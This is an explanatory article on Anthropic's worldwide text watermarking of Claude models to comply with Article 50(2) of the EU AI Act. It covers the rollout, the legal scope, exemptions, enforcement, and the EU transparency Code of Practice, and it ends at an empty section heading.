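# Anthropic's worldwide watermarking of Claude under the EU AI Act

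## What Anthropic announced and what it has done since

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of AI models that people use to write, translate, program and answer questions. Since 1 September 2026, every new Claude model has put a text watermark in its writing, a hidden statistical pattern that software can later use to estimate whether Claude had a part in a text. Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires companies that offer generative AI systems to mark the output so that a machine can recognise it as AI-generated. The company applies the watermark wherever it offers Claude, so a law firm in Chicago gets watermarked text just as a user in Paris does. Lawyers and political scientists have long asked whether rules written for the European market end up setting practice everywhere, and Claude's watermark gives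 them a new case to study.

### Tokens, marks, and who has to do the marking

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and picks one at random, weighted by those likelihoods. It then adds that piece to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that breaks off after the word "and". The model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both good candidates, and a random number decides between them. Anthropic refers to words for simplicity, while Every's explainer for general readers, *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, uses the more exact unit, the token, which may be a whole word or part of one. A long answer involves many of these random choices, and in a good share of them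 either outcome would have suited the reader equally well.

A machine-readable mark is a signal, inside a piece of content or attached to it, that software can detect whether or not a person notices it. A line such as "written with AI" at the foot of an article is a label for human readers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes the same distinction for images. A user can ask for a visible OpenAI watermark, but the company does not treat it as a machine-readable signal of where the image came from. A mark is of little use if nobody can find it, so the European duty also covers detection. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says that providers must mark their output in a machine-readable format and ensure that others can detect it as artificial.

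Anthropic uses two kinds of mark, one for text and one for files. The text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, invisible to readers and detectable with a secret key. It adds no characters to the text. The key replaces the random number in draws like the one between "overcast" and "grey", and anyone who holds the key can later check whether a passage fits it. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, it remains when somebody pastes the passage into an email, and it may survive some editing. The check gives a likelihood, which is more reliable for longer passages.

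Content Credentials are signed metadata, stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, that state how the file was made or processed. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains the open standard behind them. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), they help people understand where a digital file came from and whether anyone has altered key information about it. Detecting such changes depends on the cryptographic signature, which makes the record tamper-evident, according to Google Cloud's documentation. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG image, the metadata records that Claude made or processed the file. Any program that supports the standard can read it without a secret key.

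Taking a screenshot of an image or converting it to another format can instantly remove its Content Credential, while a text watermark disappears only as people replace the words. Plain text copied from a chat window has no file to hold a signed note, so any mark that stays with the text has to be in the wording. Neither mark contains information about the user, and Anthropic states that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, an organisation or a conversation.

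The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. Anthropic is the provider of the Claude app. A newspaper that drafts articles with the app is a deployer, while someone who privately asks it for a birthday poem is neither. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, the machine-readable marking in Article 50(2) is the provider's duty, while deployers have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to disclose deep fakes and certain published texts. One company can hold both roles. A firm that builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it under its own brand may well be a provider too. On its help page, Anthropic advises customers who put Claude into their own products to assess for themselves what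 Article 50 requires of them.

### A signature in July, headlines in August

Anthropic made its formal commitment in July 2026, when it signed the EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content ("the code"), a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 50(2) and (4). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had published the code on 10 June. It required companies to submit their forms by the evening of 27 July to appear on the first public list of signatories. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of the month. Anthropic has given only the month of its signature, but it probably signed by 27 July because of the deadline.

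Anthropic's signature was public by 31 July, two days before Article 50(2) began to apply. *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, listed the company among the signatories that day. But Claude's users couldn't learn from the list what would happen to their text.

They found that out from a help page. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* sits in the privacy and legal section of the company's support site, and PPC Land dates the update that drew attention to 10 August. On it Anthropic confirmed that it had signed the code, both as a provider of AI models and as a provider of AI systems, and set out what it would do:

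- Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August would carry marks from their first day, with watermarks in text and signed metadata in supported files.
- The marks would apply in all of Anthropic's products and "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide".
- Models launched before 2 August, for which the law includes a transition period, would follow later.
- Anthropic would help users and third parties to detect the marks, with details to come.

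PPC Land noticed that the summary at the top of the page referred to models launched "in the EU", while the detailed section below it omitted those words. A reader could have taken the summary to mean that a model released only outside the EU would not be marked. The sentence on worldwide scope strongly suggests otherwise, and every later version of the page has kept that sentence.

The press picked up the story within a day, but its reports were imprecise about the dates. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reported on 11 August that the change came "as Anthropic signs" the code, although Anthropic had signed it in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, wrote a day later that the company had already begun watermarking. According to the summary of Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026),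 the watermark covered all of Claude's text from 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) was more accurate because it tied the marks to models launched after that date.

Anthropic had decided that models launched on or after 2 August would have marks from launch, but it launched none until 1 September. In its 14 August post, Anthropic still wrote about what "future Claude models" would do, and its release notes record no watermarked model before September. So the Claude text that people were reading and arguing about in mid-August almost certainly had no watermark.

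That post of 14 August, *How Claude's text watermark works*, answered questions raised by the help page. In it, Anthropic gave July as the date of its signature and described its method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The company said it was applying the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Much of the rest reassured users that the watermark would have no effect on quality that a reader could notice, add no extra cost, and contain no information about the user. Anthropic also promised to release a detection tool "soon" and extend the watermark to older models "over the coming months".

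### The rollout from September to November

The first watermarked models were Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record their launch on 1 September and state that their text carries the watermark. Digital Citizen's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 Add Invisible Watermarks* also describes them as the first new Claude models to launch with it. Developers did not have to change their software to receive marked text. Supported image, video and audio files created by the models began carrying Content Credentials on the same day, at least when developers retrieve them through Anthropic's own interface.

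The other lines in the family, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, followed as Anthropic released new versions of them. The older models came in batches.

| Date in 2026 | Models with watermarked text | Launched before 2 August? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | No |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | No |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | No |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | No |
| 3 November | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
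| 9 November | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | No |
| By 10 November | Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | Yes |

Accounts differ on which models Anthropic began watermarking on 3 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle*, passed on a report of an email that Anthropic had sent to business customers in late October, according to which four older models would carry the watermark from that date: Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic listed only the first three in its release notes. The 10 November version of its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, matches the release notes. The page had a table of 18 models with two columns for watermarked text (in Anthropic's own products and through cloud companies) and one for Content Credentials in files. Fourteen models had all three ticks. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had only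 one, presumably for files. Either the email included Opus 4.6 prematurely or Anthropic held the model back at the last moment. The release notes and help page are better evidence because Anthropic published them itself, whereas the email is reported secondhand.

Anthropic had not changed the table by 13 November, so 14 of the 18 models had the text watermark and four older ones apparently did not. The law's transition period for systems already on the market ran until 2 December, and Anthropic had scheduled one of the four, Sonnet 4.5, to retire from its developer interface on 30 November.

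On the models that have it, the watermark covers text from all of Anthropic's own products:

- the Claude app;
- Claude Platform, the interface through which developers call the models from their own software;
- Claude Code, for programming;
- Claude Cowork, for office work with files;
- Claude Tag, which works inside the messaging service Slack.

The watermark also covers text from Claude models that customers use through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. It operates at the level of the model, so it is present whichever product or company provides access. Many businesses use Claude only through one of these cloud services. Content Credentials are less consistently available, because Claude attaches them when it creates a file and some of the cloud services don't offer that feature.

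On Sonnet 4.6, an older model, the watermark is less reliable when a developer changes certain settings, broadly those that control how random the output is. The late-October email included the same warning about Opus 4.6. Newer models don't allow such changes, as Cornelißen points out, so the problem should become less common as developers move to them. The rollout does not add watermarks to existing text, so a report that Opus 4.7 drafted in October will remain unwatermarked, as will everything Claude wrote before the summer.

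All of this rests on Anthropic's own account of its models. Few outsiders can test it, because as of November the company was giving only selected organisations access to the text detector. But Anthropic has named the models and the cloud services, so a regulator or newsroom with access to the detector could check the account by testing a long passage from any of the 14 watermarked models.

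## What Article 50(2) requires and whom it reaches

Article 50(2) briefly sets out the duties to mark AI output and make it detectable, the standards for both, and a few exceptions. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), guidelines that explain in 155 paragraphs how the Commission interprets all of Article 50. The guidelines matter because the Commission also enforces the rule against Anthropic. But they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

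The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines less than two weeks before the duty began. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, put off formal adoption until all the translations were ready and added that the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian. So Anthropic could read the Commission's view before the duty began, though perhaps only as a draft.

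### Marking and detection

The duty applies to AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. According to the European Commission, it covers an output even if the system produced only part of it, so it includes a report that mixes Claude's paragraphs with the author's.

Article 50(2) does not require a watermark. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list watermarks as one example, along with metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logs and fingerprints, and a provider may use one technique or several. In principle, a company could record everything its system writes and check suspicious texts against that record. For a chatbot, that would mean storing a vast number of private conversations, and the Commission wants marking to show how a text was made without processing information about who made it. A watermark without user data, like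 Claude's, fits that requirement much more easily.

The duty applies to AI systems, and Article 50 does not explicitly cover the general-purpose models they run on. A company that sells its own chatbot built on Claude therefore has its own duty to mark. According to the European Commission, the company may rely on the model developer's mark but must still be able to demonstrate that the mark complies. Partly for this reason, the Commission encourages developers to mark at the model level. So when Anthropic watermarks text that Claude generates for other companies' products, it is probably helping those companies comply more than it is meeting a duty of its own.

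The Commission states explicitly that a provider fails to comply if it marks its output but leaves people without a way to detect the mark. It expects detection to be available to anyone who might come across the content, and to give a result that a person can understand. Ideally, people would run the check on their own device using a public industry standard. Where no such standard exists, as may be the case for watermarks at first, a provider may temporarily offer its own detector, as long as it works with other providers' detectors.

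Article 50(5) adds that people must get this information no later than their first exposure to the content. The European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when somebody opens the detector to check where a text came from. This is generous, because the literal wording might seem to call for a notice on every text. Without the Commission's interpretation, an invisible watermark could hardly satisfy the Act.

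Anthropic's compliance looks weaker on detection than on marking. Its restricted release of the text detector, as it stood in November, falls short of the guidelines because most people who read Claude's text could not check it for a watermark. But Anthropic has also signed the code, which has its own measures on detection, so whether it complies depends partly on what those measures allow.

### Four standards and one qualifier

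A provider's methods for marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The European Commission defines the terms roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** the provider can detect its marks, and people can use them to tell the system's output from other content.
- **Reliable:** detection is accurate under normal conditions, across the whole variety of content that the system produces.
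- **Robust:** detection remains accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across companies and systems, whichever marking technique each provider uses.

Text watermarks have most trouble with robustness, because thorough rewriting removes them, and with interoperability, because another company's detector lacks the key.

The Act requires solutions to meet the four standards only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limitations of each type of content and the cost (SpringLex, *Article 50 Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, an online copy of the provision). The Commission considers feasibility an objective test that depends on the available technology, not on what a particular company can afford. Providers do not have to use experimental methods, but they must keep up as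 the state of the art improves. Cost matters mainly where a strong mark would achieve little. For example, simple metadata may be enough for a car's navigation system, whose output never leaves the car.

The feasibility qualifier appears in the sentence about quality, while the sentence that imposes the duty to mark has no such condition. On a strict reading, then, a provider may offer an imperfect watermark but can't leave text unmarked just because it is difficult to mark. The European Commission is a little more lenient and exempts some real-time content, such as scenes that a video game generates and immediately discards, if marking is not feasible and the players know that AI made them. The difference hardly matters for ordinary text now, because a large developer would struggle to argue that watermarking text is impossible when Anthropic does it for most of its models.

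### The deployer's separate duty to label

Visible labels are a separate duty, which Article 50(4) places on deployers. It covers text only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its official questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission warns that deployers cannot simply rely on a provider's machine-readable mark to disclose a deep fake. The same reasoning applies to text under the guidelines, which require that readers be able to notice the label without any special tool. A newspaper that has to label an article therefore can't use Claude's watermark as the label.

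Many newspapers will not have to label anything, because Article 50(4) exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. The review must address the substance and include fact-checking, so a spell-check does not count. Article 50(2) has no such exception, so Anthropic must mark a Claude draft even if an editor checks every line and publishes it without a label. Private use does not exempt the provider either. In the European Commission's example, someone who makes a personal Christmas card with deep fakes does not have to label them, but the provider of the AI system must still mark them.

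### How far the duty reaches outside the EU

The Act applies to Anthropic even though the company is based in the United States. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. Anthropic offers the Claude app to people in the EU under its own name, which is enough to bring the company under Article 50(2).

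Article 2(1)(c) goes further and covers providers outside the EU if the output of their system is used inside the EU, even when the system itself is not on sale there. For example, an American company might sell a writing tool only in the United States. If a customer uses it to write a brochure for shoppers in Spain, the output is used in the EU and the Act, read literally, covers the company.

Applied literally, that rule would cover almost every AI developer in the world, since texts cross borders all the time. The corresponding recital is narrower and refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), published in *Data Protection Ireland*, describes this difference as slight but material. The recital would cover the American company only if it intended its output for use in the EU, whereas the article requires only that the output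 be used there. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the article's broader wording carries more weight.

The European Commission takes a position between the two. In paragraph 10 of the guidelines, it accepts that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider within scope if its system is not on the EU market. The test is roughly whether the provider could have foreseen the use. The American company would be safe if a customer emailed one text to a cousin in Madrid, but much less safe if it knew that its customers regularly wrote for Spanish readers. Even where the exception applies, the authorities can still treat the output itself as non-compliant.

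As written, the carve-out does not help Anthropic, because Claude is on the EU market. Paragraph 10 also leaves open how the duty applies to text that a system on sale in the EU produces for users elsewhere. If a law firm in Chicago asks Claude to draft a letter to a client in Lyon, and the client reads and acts on it in France, the output is used in the EU and Article 2(1)(c) covers it. It is unclear whether the duty also covers a memo that only people in Chicago will read, because the memo's only connection with the EU is that the same app is available there.

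The Act probably does not require Anthropic to mark the memo. Article 1, in Osborne Clarke's copy, describes the Act as rules for AI systems that companies place on the market, put into service or use in the Union, and gives its purpose as protection against harmful effects there. A memo that stays in Chicago has no such effects. One could argue that all of the system's outputs need marks once it is on the EU market, because Article 50(2) refers to outputs without any territorial limit, and nobody can be certain until the Court of Justice rules on the point. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because Claude writes the letter and the memo in exactly the same way, and often nobody knows at that moment where a text will end up.

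### What providers need not mark

Some of the exemptions are in Article 50(2) itself. Others come from the European Commission, which reasons that the duty exists to prevent deception, so it does not target content that people are not meant to read or act on. A court could disagree with the Commission's exemptions, but it would have to apply those in the Act.

| Output | Basis | Limits |
|---|---|---|
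| Standard editing, such as correcting grammar and spelling | Article 50(2) | The edit must not materially change meaning, style or intent |
| Output that does not substantially alter the user's material, such as a transcription | Article 50(2) | Depends on the individual case |
| Output of systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime | Article 50(2) | Only for that purpose |
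| Source code | Guidelines | Can include comments that are an integral part of the code |
| Very short outputs, such as single words and image captions | Guidelines | The guidelines set no exact length |
| Messages between machines | Guidelines | No person may see them |
| An AI agent's reasoning steps and browser actions | Guidelines | Content that the agent produces for people still needs a mark |
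| Intermediate material in industrial and product development | Guidelines | The final product still needs a mark |
| Internal technical output in business and industry | Guidelines | Several strict conditions |

The line between editing and writing is probably the one that comes up most often for a tool like Claude. The Commission treats light stylistic polishing as exempt. It also exempts translation, where the machine produces every word but the meaning remains the author's. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text. If a user asks Claude to fix the commas in a letter, Anthropic does not have to mark the result, but it does have to mark a more persuasive version that the user asks for next.

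The exemption for source code also covers database queries, configuration files and scripts, so much of what Claude Code produces needs no mark. An explanation of the code written for the user is ordinary text and would normally need one.

The business exemption, by contrast, is narrow, and all of its conditions must be met. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or instructions for maintaining a machine. It must be intended only for a limited group of professionals, defined in advance, who all work for the provider or the deployer. It must also be intended to stay inside the company, with safeguards to keep it there. The European Commission rules out public and consumer-facing systems. A bank that asks Claude for an internal strategy paper would not qualify, even if the paper is highly confidential, because strategy is not technical output.

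An exemption removes the duty to mark text, but a provider can still choose to mark it. That may well be easier than working out whether each request is exempt.

### Deadlines, enforcement and fines

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and was published in the EU's Official Journal nine days before that date. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2), so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The extra four months covered only marking and detection, so providers of older chatbots still had to ensure from 2 August that people were told they were dealing with an AI, unless that was obvious. Text generated before August does not need to be marked retroactively.

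The transition period applies to systems, but Anthropic planned its rollout by model. The Claude app was on the market long before August, so Anthropic might have argued that everything in the app, including new models, had until December. It instead marked new models from launch, which was the safer course. The deadline for older models passed on 2 December. Four of them apparently lacked the watermark in mid-November. If Anthropic's own app still gave EU users unmarked text from any of those four after the deadline, it is hard to see how the company complied. Other companies that build products on the models would be responsible for missing marks in those products.

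National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, enforce Article 50 against most AI systems. But the AI Omnibus gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both, with some exceptions for particular sectors. Anthropic developed both the Claude app and the models behind it, so it answers to the Commission, which also wrote the guidelines. A Dutch retailer that builds a customer service chatbot on Claude would answer to the Dutch authorities.

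The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. National authorities can also ask it to look into a case, and it then has four months to tell them whether it will act. It can demand information, inspect a company's premises in the EU and order access to its AI systems. If the company offers commitments that would solve the problem, the Office can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise it sends the company its preliminary findings before deciding whether to order changes or impose a fine. It can also restrict a system or withdraw it from the EU market, which might hurt a large developer more than the fine.

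The European Commission's questions and answers give the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The higher amount applies to all but small and mid-sized companies. For companies under this rule, the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds 500 million euros, and Anthropic's turnover is almost certainly well above that. A company with a turnover of 5 billion euros, for example, could be fined up to 150 million.

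A company that ignores a decision risks further payments for every day of delay. The European Union capped these payments in rather clumsy wording that most naturally means 5% of average daily turnover. For the company with annual turnover of 5 billion euros, the cap would be about 685,000 euros a day.

These are maximum fines, and the authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. But the percentage applies to worldwide sales, even though the breach concerns only the EU. A developer that earns most of its money in America and a little in Europe would face the same maximum as a rival with the same worldwide sales that earns all its money in Europe.

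## What the code adds and why Anthropic signed it

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their output and make it detectable, but largely leaves the method to them. The code specifies which kinds of mark a signatory must use, how long a text has to be before it needs a watermark, and who must be able to check for one. Signing also changes how the authorities supervise a company, which is the main practical incentive to sign.

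### Nine months of drafting

The European Commission organised the drafting but left the writing to outsiders. Its AI Office called for participants on 4 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice*, and appointed six independent experts to lead the work. More than 187 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states took part, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the code.

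The experts worked in two groups. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking and detection by providers, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan led the group on labelling by deployers. The European Commission said when the process began that participants included AI companies and developers of watermarking techniques. Firms that would have to apply the rules could therefore comment on them while they were being written.

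A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the first draft to 17 December 2025 and predicts that regulators and courts would use the code as a reference point, even though it was voluntary. The second draft followed on 5 March, after a survey and workshops in January. It took in written comments from hundreds of participants and observers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). Agence Europe covered the new version under the headline *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. The final text came out on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duty began to apply.

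The code had no special legal value until the European Commission had assessed it. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded on 8 July that the code adequately covers the duties in Article 50(2), (4) and (5), and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that view a day later. Companies could sign before the assessment without much risk. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that every signature was conditional on a positive assessment.

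"Adequate" means that signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU. The code is still not law, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have written common rules that bound every provider and deployer. That possibility probably gave the industry a good reason to help the drafting succeed.

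The European Commission says the code imposes no obligations beyond the Act, which is formally right because signing is voluntary. But the Act lets providers choose their techniques, while signatories must carry out every mandatory measure in their section of the code. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

### Two marks for files, one for plain text

The code concludes that, for most content, no single marking technique yet meets all four of the Act's standards. It therefore requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video and "containerised" text, meaning text inside a structured file such as a PDF or Word document.

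The first layer is digitally signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, that records whether AI generated or altered the content. The second is an invisible watermark in the content itself. The watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, but when the metadata survives, it is clearer evidence than a statistical test for the watermark.

Anthropic's description of its marks fits this scheme better for text than for images. On 3 December its help page described watermarks for text only. If that description is complete, a picture made by Claude has one layer where the code normally requires two. This may be because some files fall outside the duty, such as a chart that ordinary software draws from a table of figures. The code also accepts a single technique if the company can prove to the authorities that it performs as well as the prescribed combination. Still, the second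 layer is meant to cover weaknesses such as a label that disappears in a screenshot.

Free-form text, such as the reply in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. Signatories must apply it to text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words of English. The drafters chose that length because current methods are at least basically reliable there, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve. The amount of text in 200 tokens varies, because different models divide text into tokens differently and the same passage usually takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

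The Commission's guidelines exempt very short outputs but don't set a length. The code's threshold does, so signatories know which outputs are short enough to leave without a watermark. Suppose Claude writes a four-sentence email of 90 tokens. Article 50(2) seems to cover the email because it is more than a caption, but a signatory may still leave it without a watermark. A company that had not signed would have to argue that marking such a short text is not technically feasible.

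Anthropic makes little use of this exemption. According to its help page, the watermark applies to all text from supported models, including short replies. On 3 December, the page listed 19 models, all with watermarked text at least in Anthropic's own products, including the four that had apparently lacked it in mid-November. The transition period had ended the day before, so the company either met the deadline or narrowly missed it.

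The code is stricter about logs and fingerprints than the Act's recitals are, and lets a signatory use them only as a supplement. A developer that only kept a searchable record of everything its chatbot wrote would not satisfy the code.

### Who must be able to check

A signatory must offer a free way to detect every kind of mark it uses. It can publish a specification for building a detector, release detection software, or run an online service. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups never pay. A signatory must also delete submitted content as soon as it has checked it.

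Under the code, the public must generally have access to the detector for any content it may see. The code makes an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because checking a short or edited passage can give a misleading result. For example, a teacher might run a single paragraph of a pupil's essay through a detector and treat a weak signal as proof. Signatories may therefore restrict the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as authorities, fact-checkers, the media and universities. They may do so only to the extent that the method is less reliable, and only until better methods become the state of the art.

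This exception largely answers the doubt about Anthropic's restricted detector. The code allows signatories to restrict their detectors for a limited time, while the guidelines appear to treat this as a failure. The two documents are hard to reconcile on this point, although the Commission approved both within a fortnight. The Commission assesses signatories mainly against the code, so Anthropic is probably safe for now. A court could disagree, because neither document binds the courts.

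Someone who suspects that AI wrote a text would currently have to try one developer's detector after another. Signatories must address this by the code's next deadline, 2 February 2027. They can build a shared detector or adopt a common access method that sends each query to the relevant detectors. They can also add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that indicates which company's detector to use.

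A signpost looks like the hardest of these for plain text. It would need to be in the wording or characters, where anyone could read it without a key, which would make it easier to remove or forge. The drafters evidently anticipated this, since they require any such solution to include safeguards against misuse and not to weaken the other watermarks.

### Tests without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks and detectors before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. They must measure error rates on content of varied length and subject, using both their own system's output and other material, and repeat the measurements after common alterations. For text, these include paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. The tests must also cover deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying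 it to content the system never produced.

The code calls for low error rates but gives no figure. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own, and they do not have to involve outside experts. So a signatory largely evaluates itself, although the authorities can request its documentation and access to its tools. It is also unclear how well a text watermark has to survive rewriting. A company could report that half of its watermarks disappear after paraphrasing and still argue that nothing better is feasible, and the authorities would have no agreed figure to compare its result with.

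The code's measures against removing marks are also narrow. A signatory may not offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks. Its terms or documentation must also prohibit deliberately removing metadata, except for purposes such as security audits and research. Because that prohibition covers only metadata, the code does not require Anthropic to forbid users from rewriting Claude's text to remove the watermark.

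The ban on circumvention tools also does not apply to companies that have not signed. Some services rewrite AI text specifically to get it past detectors, and the code does not stop them unless they sign. A general-purpose chatbot that paraphrases on request is probably allowed too, even if its developer has signed, because its purpose is not to evade detection.

### Which systems the commitment covers

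Signatories commit to marking output from AI systems that they "place on the market or put into service in the Union". If a signatory sells one product in Europe and another only in the United States, the code requires it to mark only the European product's output.

Claude is harder to place because Anthropic offers the same app on both sides of the Atlantic. The code's wording identifies systems without specifying where their users are. Read literally, it could cover everything the app writes, including a memo that never leaves Chicago. But the provider section applies only within the scope of the legal obligations, and the Act itself leaves open whether those obligations cover such a memo. For detection, the drafters explicitly mention availability only in the Union. Anthropic's promise to mark Claude's text worldwide therefore went beyond what the code clearly required.

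### What Anthropic said and what the Commission offered

In its August post, Anthropic wrote that it was introducing the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act". It then said that it had signed the code and that "this requires" providers to mark AI-generated text. The signature did not create that duty, although the wording could easily suggest that it did. The help page adds a milder reason, that marks can give people useful context about what they read.

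The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic had disclosed the watermark on a help page, with no product announcement, and the firm considered this a fair sign that the watermark was a compliance measure and not a new feature. That is plausible, although Anthropic published its fuller explanation among its announcements a few days later.

Compliance explains the watermark better than it explains the signature, because a company can comply without signing. The benefits of signing are a better explanation for the signature. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises greater predictability, legal certainty and less administrative work. The guidelines and the questions and answers on signing give the details.

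| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duty under Article 50(2) | Applies | Applies |
| Choice of method | Must follow the whole provider section | Free, if the result is equally adequate |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the company follows the code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
| Comparison of its measures with the code ("gap analysis") | Not needed | May be needed |
| Requests for information and access | Probably fewer | Probably more |
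| Fines | Authorities may treat commitments carried out under the code as a mitigating factor | Only other mitigating factors can help |

These promises are fairly modest. The authorities will "focus" on adherence but can look beyond it, and the law firm Reed Smith points out that they keep their power to investigate. A lower fine is possible but not guaranteed, and it depends on what the company has done, so signing the code without acting on it would not reduce a fine.

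Morais Leitão stresses another advantage of signing: companies outside the code will have to defend their methods case by case before various authorities. This matters less to Anthropic than to many others, because the AI Office supervises Anthropic's own products and is the main authority it has to convince.

Anthropic probably gains most from the code accepting that a watermark alone is enough for chat text and that most readers can do without a detector for now. These are perhaps the two weakest parts of any text-marking scheme, and without the code the company would have to persuade the AI Office to accept them. In return, Anthropic must also follow the less convenient measures, including the second layer for files and the February deadline. It can withdraw by letter, but it would then lose the benefits.

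### Why it signed in two roles

Anthropic signed the code both as a provider of AI systems, such as the Claude app, and as a provider of the models that other companies build into their own products. Article 50(2) does not directly bind model providers, but they may sign voluntarily to show that their marks meet its requirements. The code's commitments then apply to their models.

This helps companies that build on Claude, such as the Dutch retailer with its customer service chatbot. The retailer can use Anthropic's watermark, rely on Anthropic's tests, reuse its documentation, and direct people to its detector as far as Anthropic makes one available. Designing and testing its own text watermark would be a serious burden for a small firm.

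The retailer still bears the responsibility. If it passes Claude's replies through a second program that rewrites them, the watermark may not survive, and the retailer would have to notice. It would also have to notice if it used an older Claude model with certain settings that make the watermark unreliable. Anthropic's signature does not cover the retailer, which would have to sign too to get the lighter supervision for itself. The argument about dealing with various authorities is stronger for the retailer, because national regulators supervise its chatbot.

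Anthropic says it aims to help customers meet their own obligations. European businesses that need marked output also have a reason to prefer a model that already provides it, a commercial benefit that Anthropic does not mention. The European Commission says marking may also count among the measures that developers of the most capable models take against systemic risks under a separate part of the Act.

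### If Anthropic had not signed

If Anthropic had not signed the code by the July deadline, Article 50(2) would still have applied to the Claude app on the same dates, with the same maximum fines. The European Commission says on its page about the guidelines that companies outside the code must demonstrate compliance through "alternative equivalently adequate means". Anthropic would have had to mark Claude's text anyway, and only the way it proved that its method was good enough would have changed.

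Anthropic could have chosen another method. A company that hasn't signed the code could try to rely on a log of its output, for example, but the AI Office might well ask it to compare that approach with the code, under which a log alone is insufficient. With most alternatives, a company would end up adopting something like the code's own measures. The prediction on Mondaq has held up in this respect, because the code is now a benchmark even for companies that reject it.

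The law explains why there is a mark, and the code probably helped determine its form. Signing the code mattered more for Claude as a model that other companies build into their products, because otherwise Anthropic could have left those companies to mark the text themselves. Even without signing, Anthropic might have marked everything, since putting a watermark into the model once is simpler than maintaining marked and unmarked versions.

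### A different explanation in 2025

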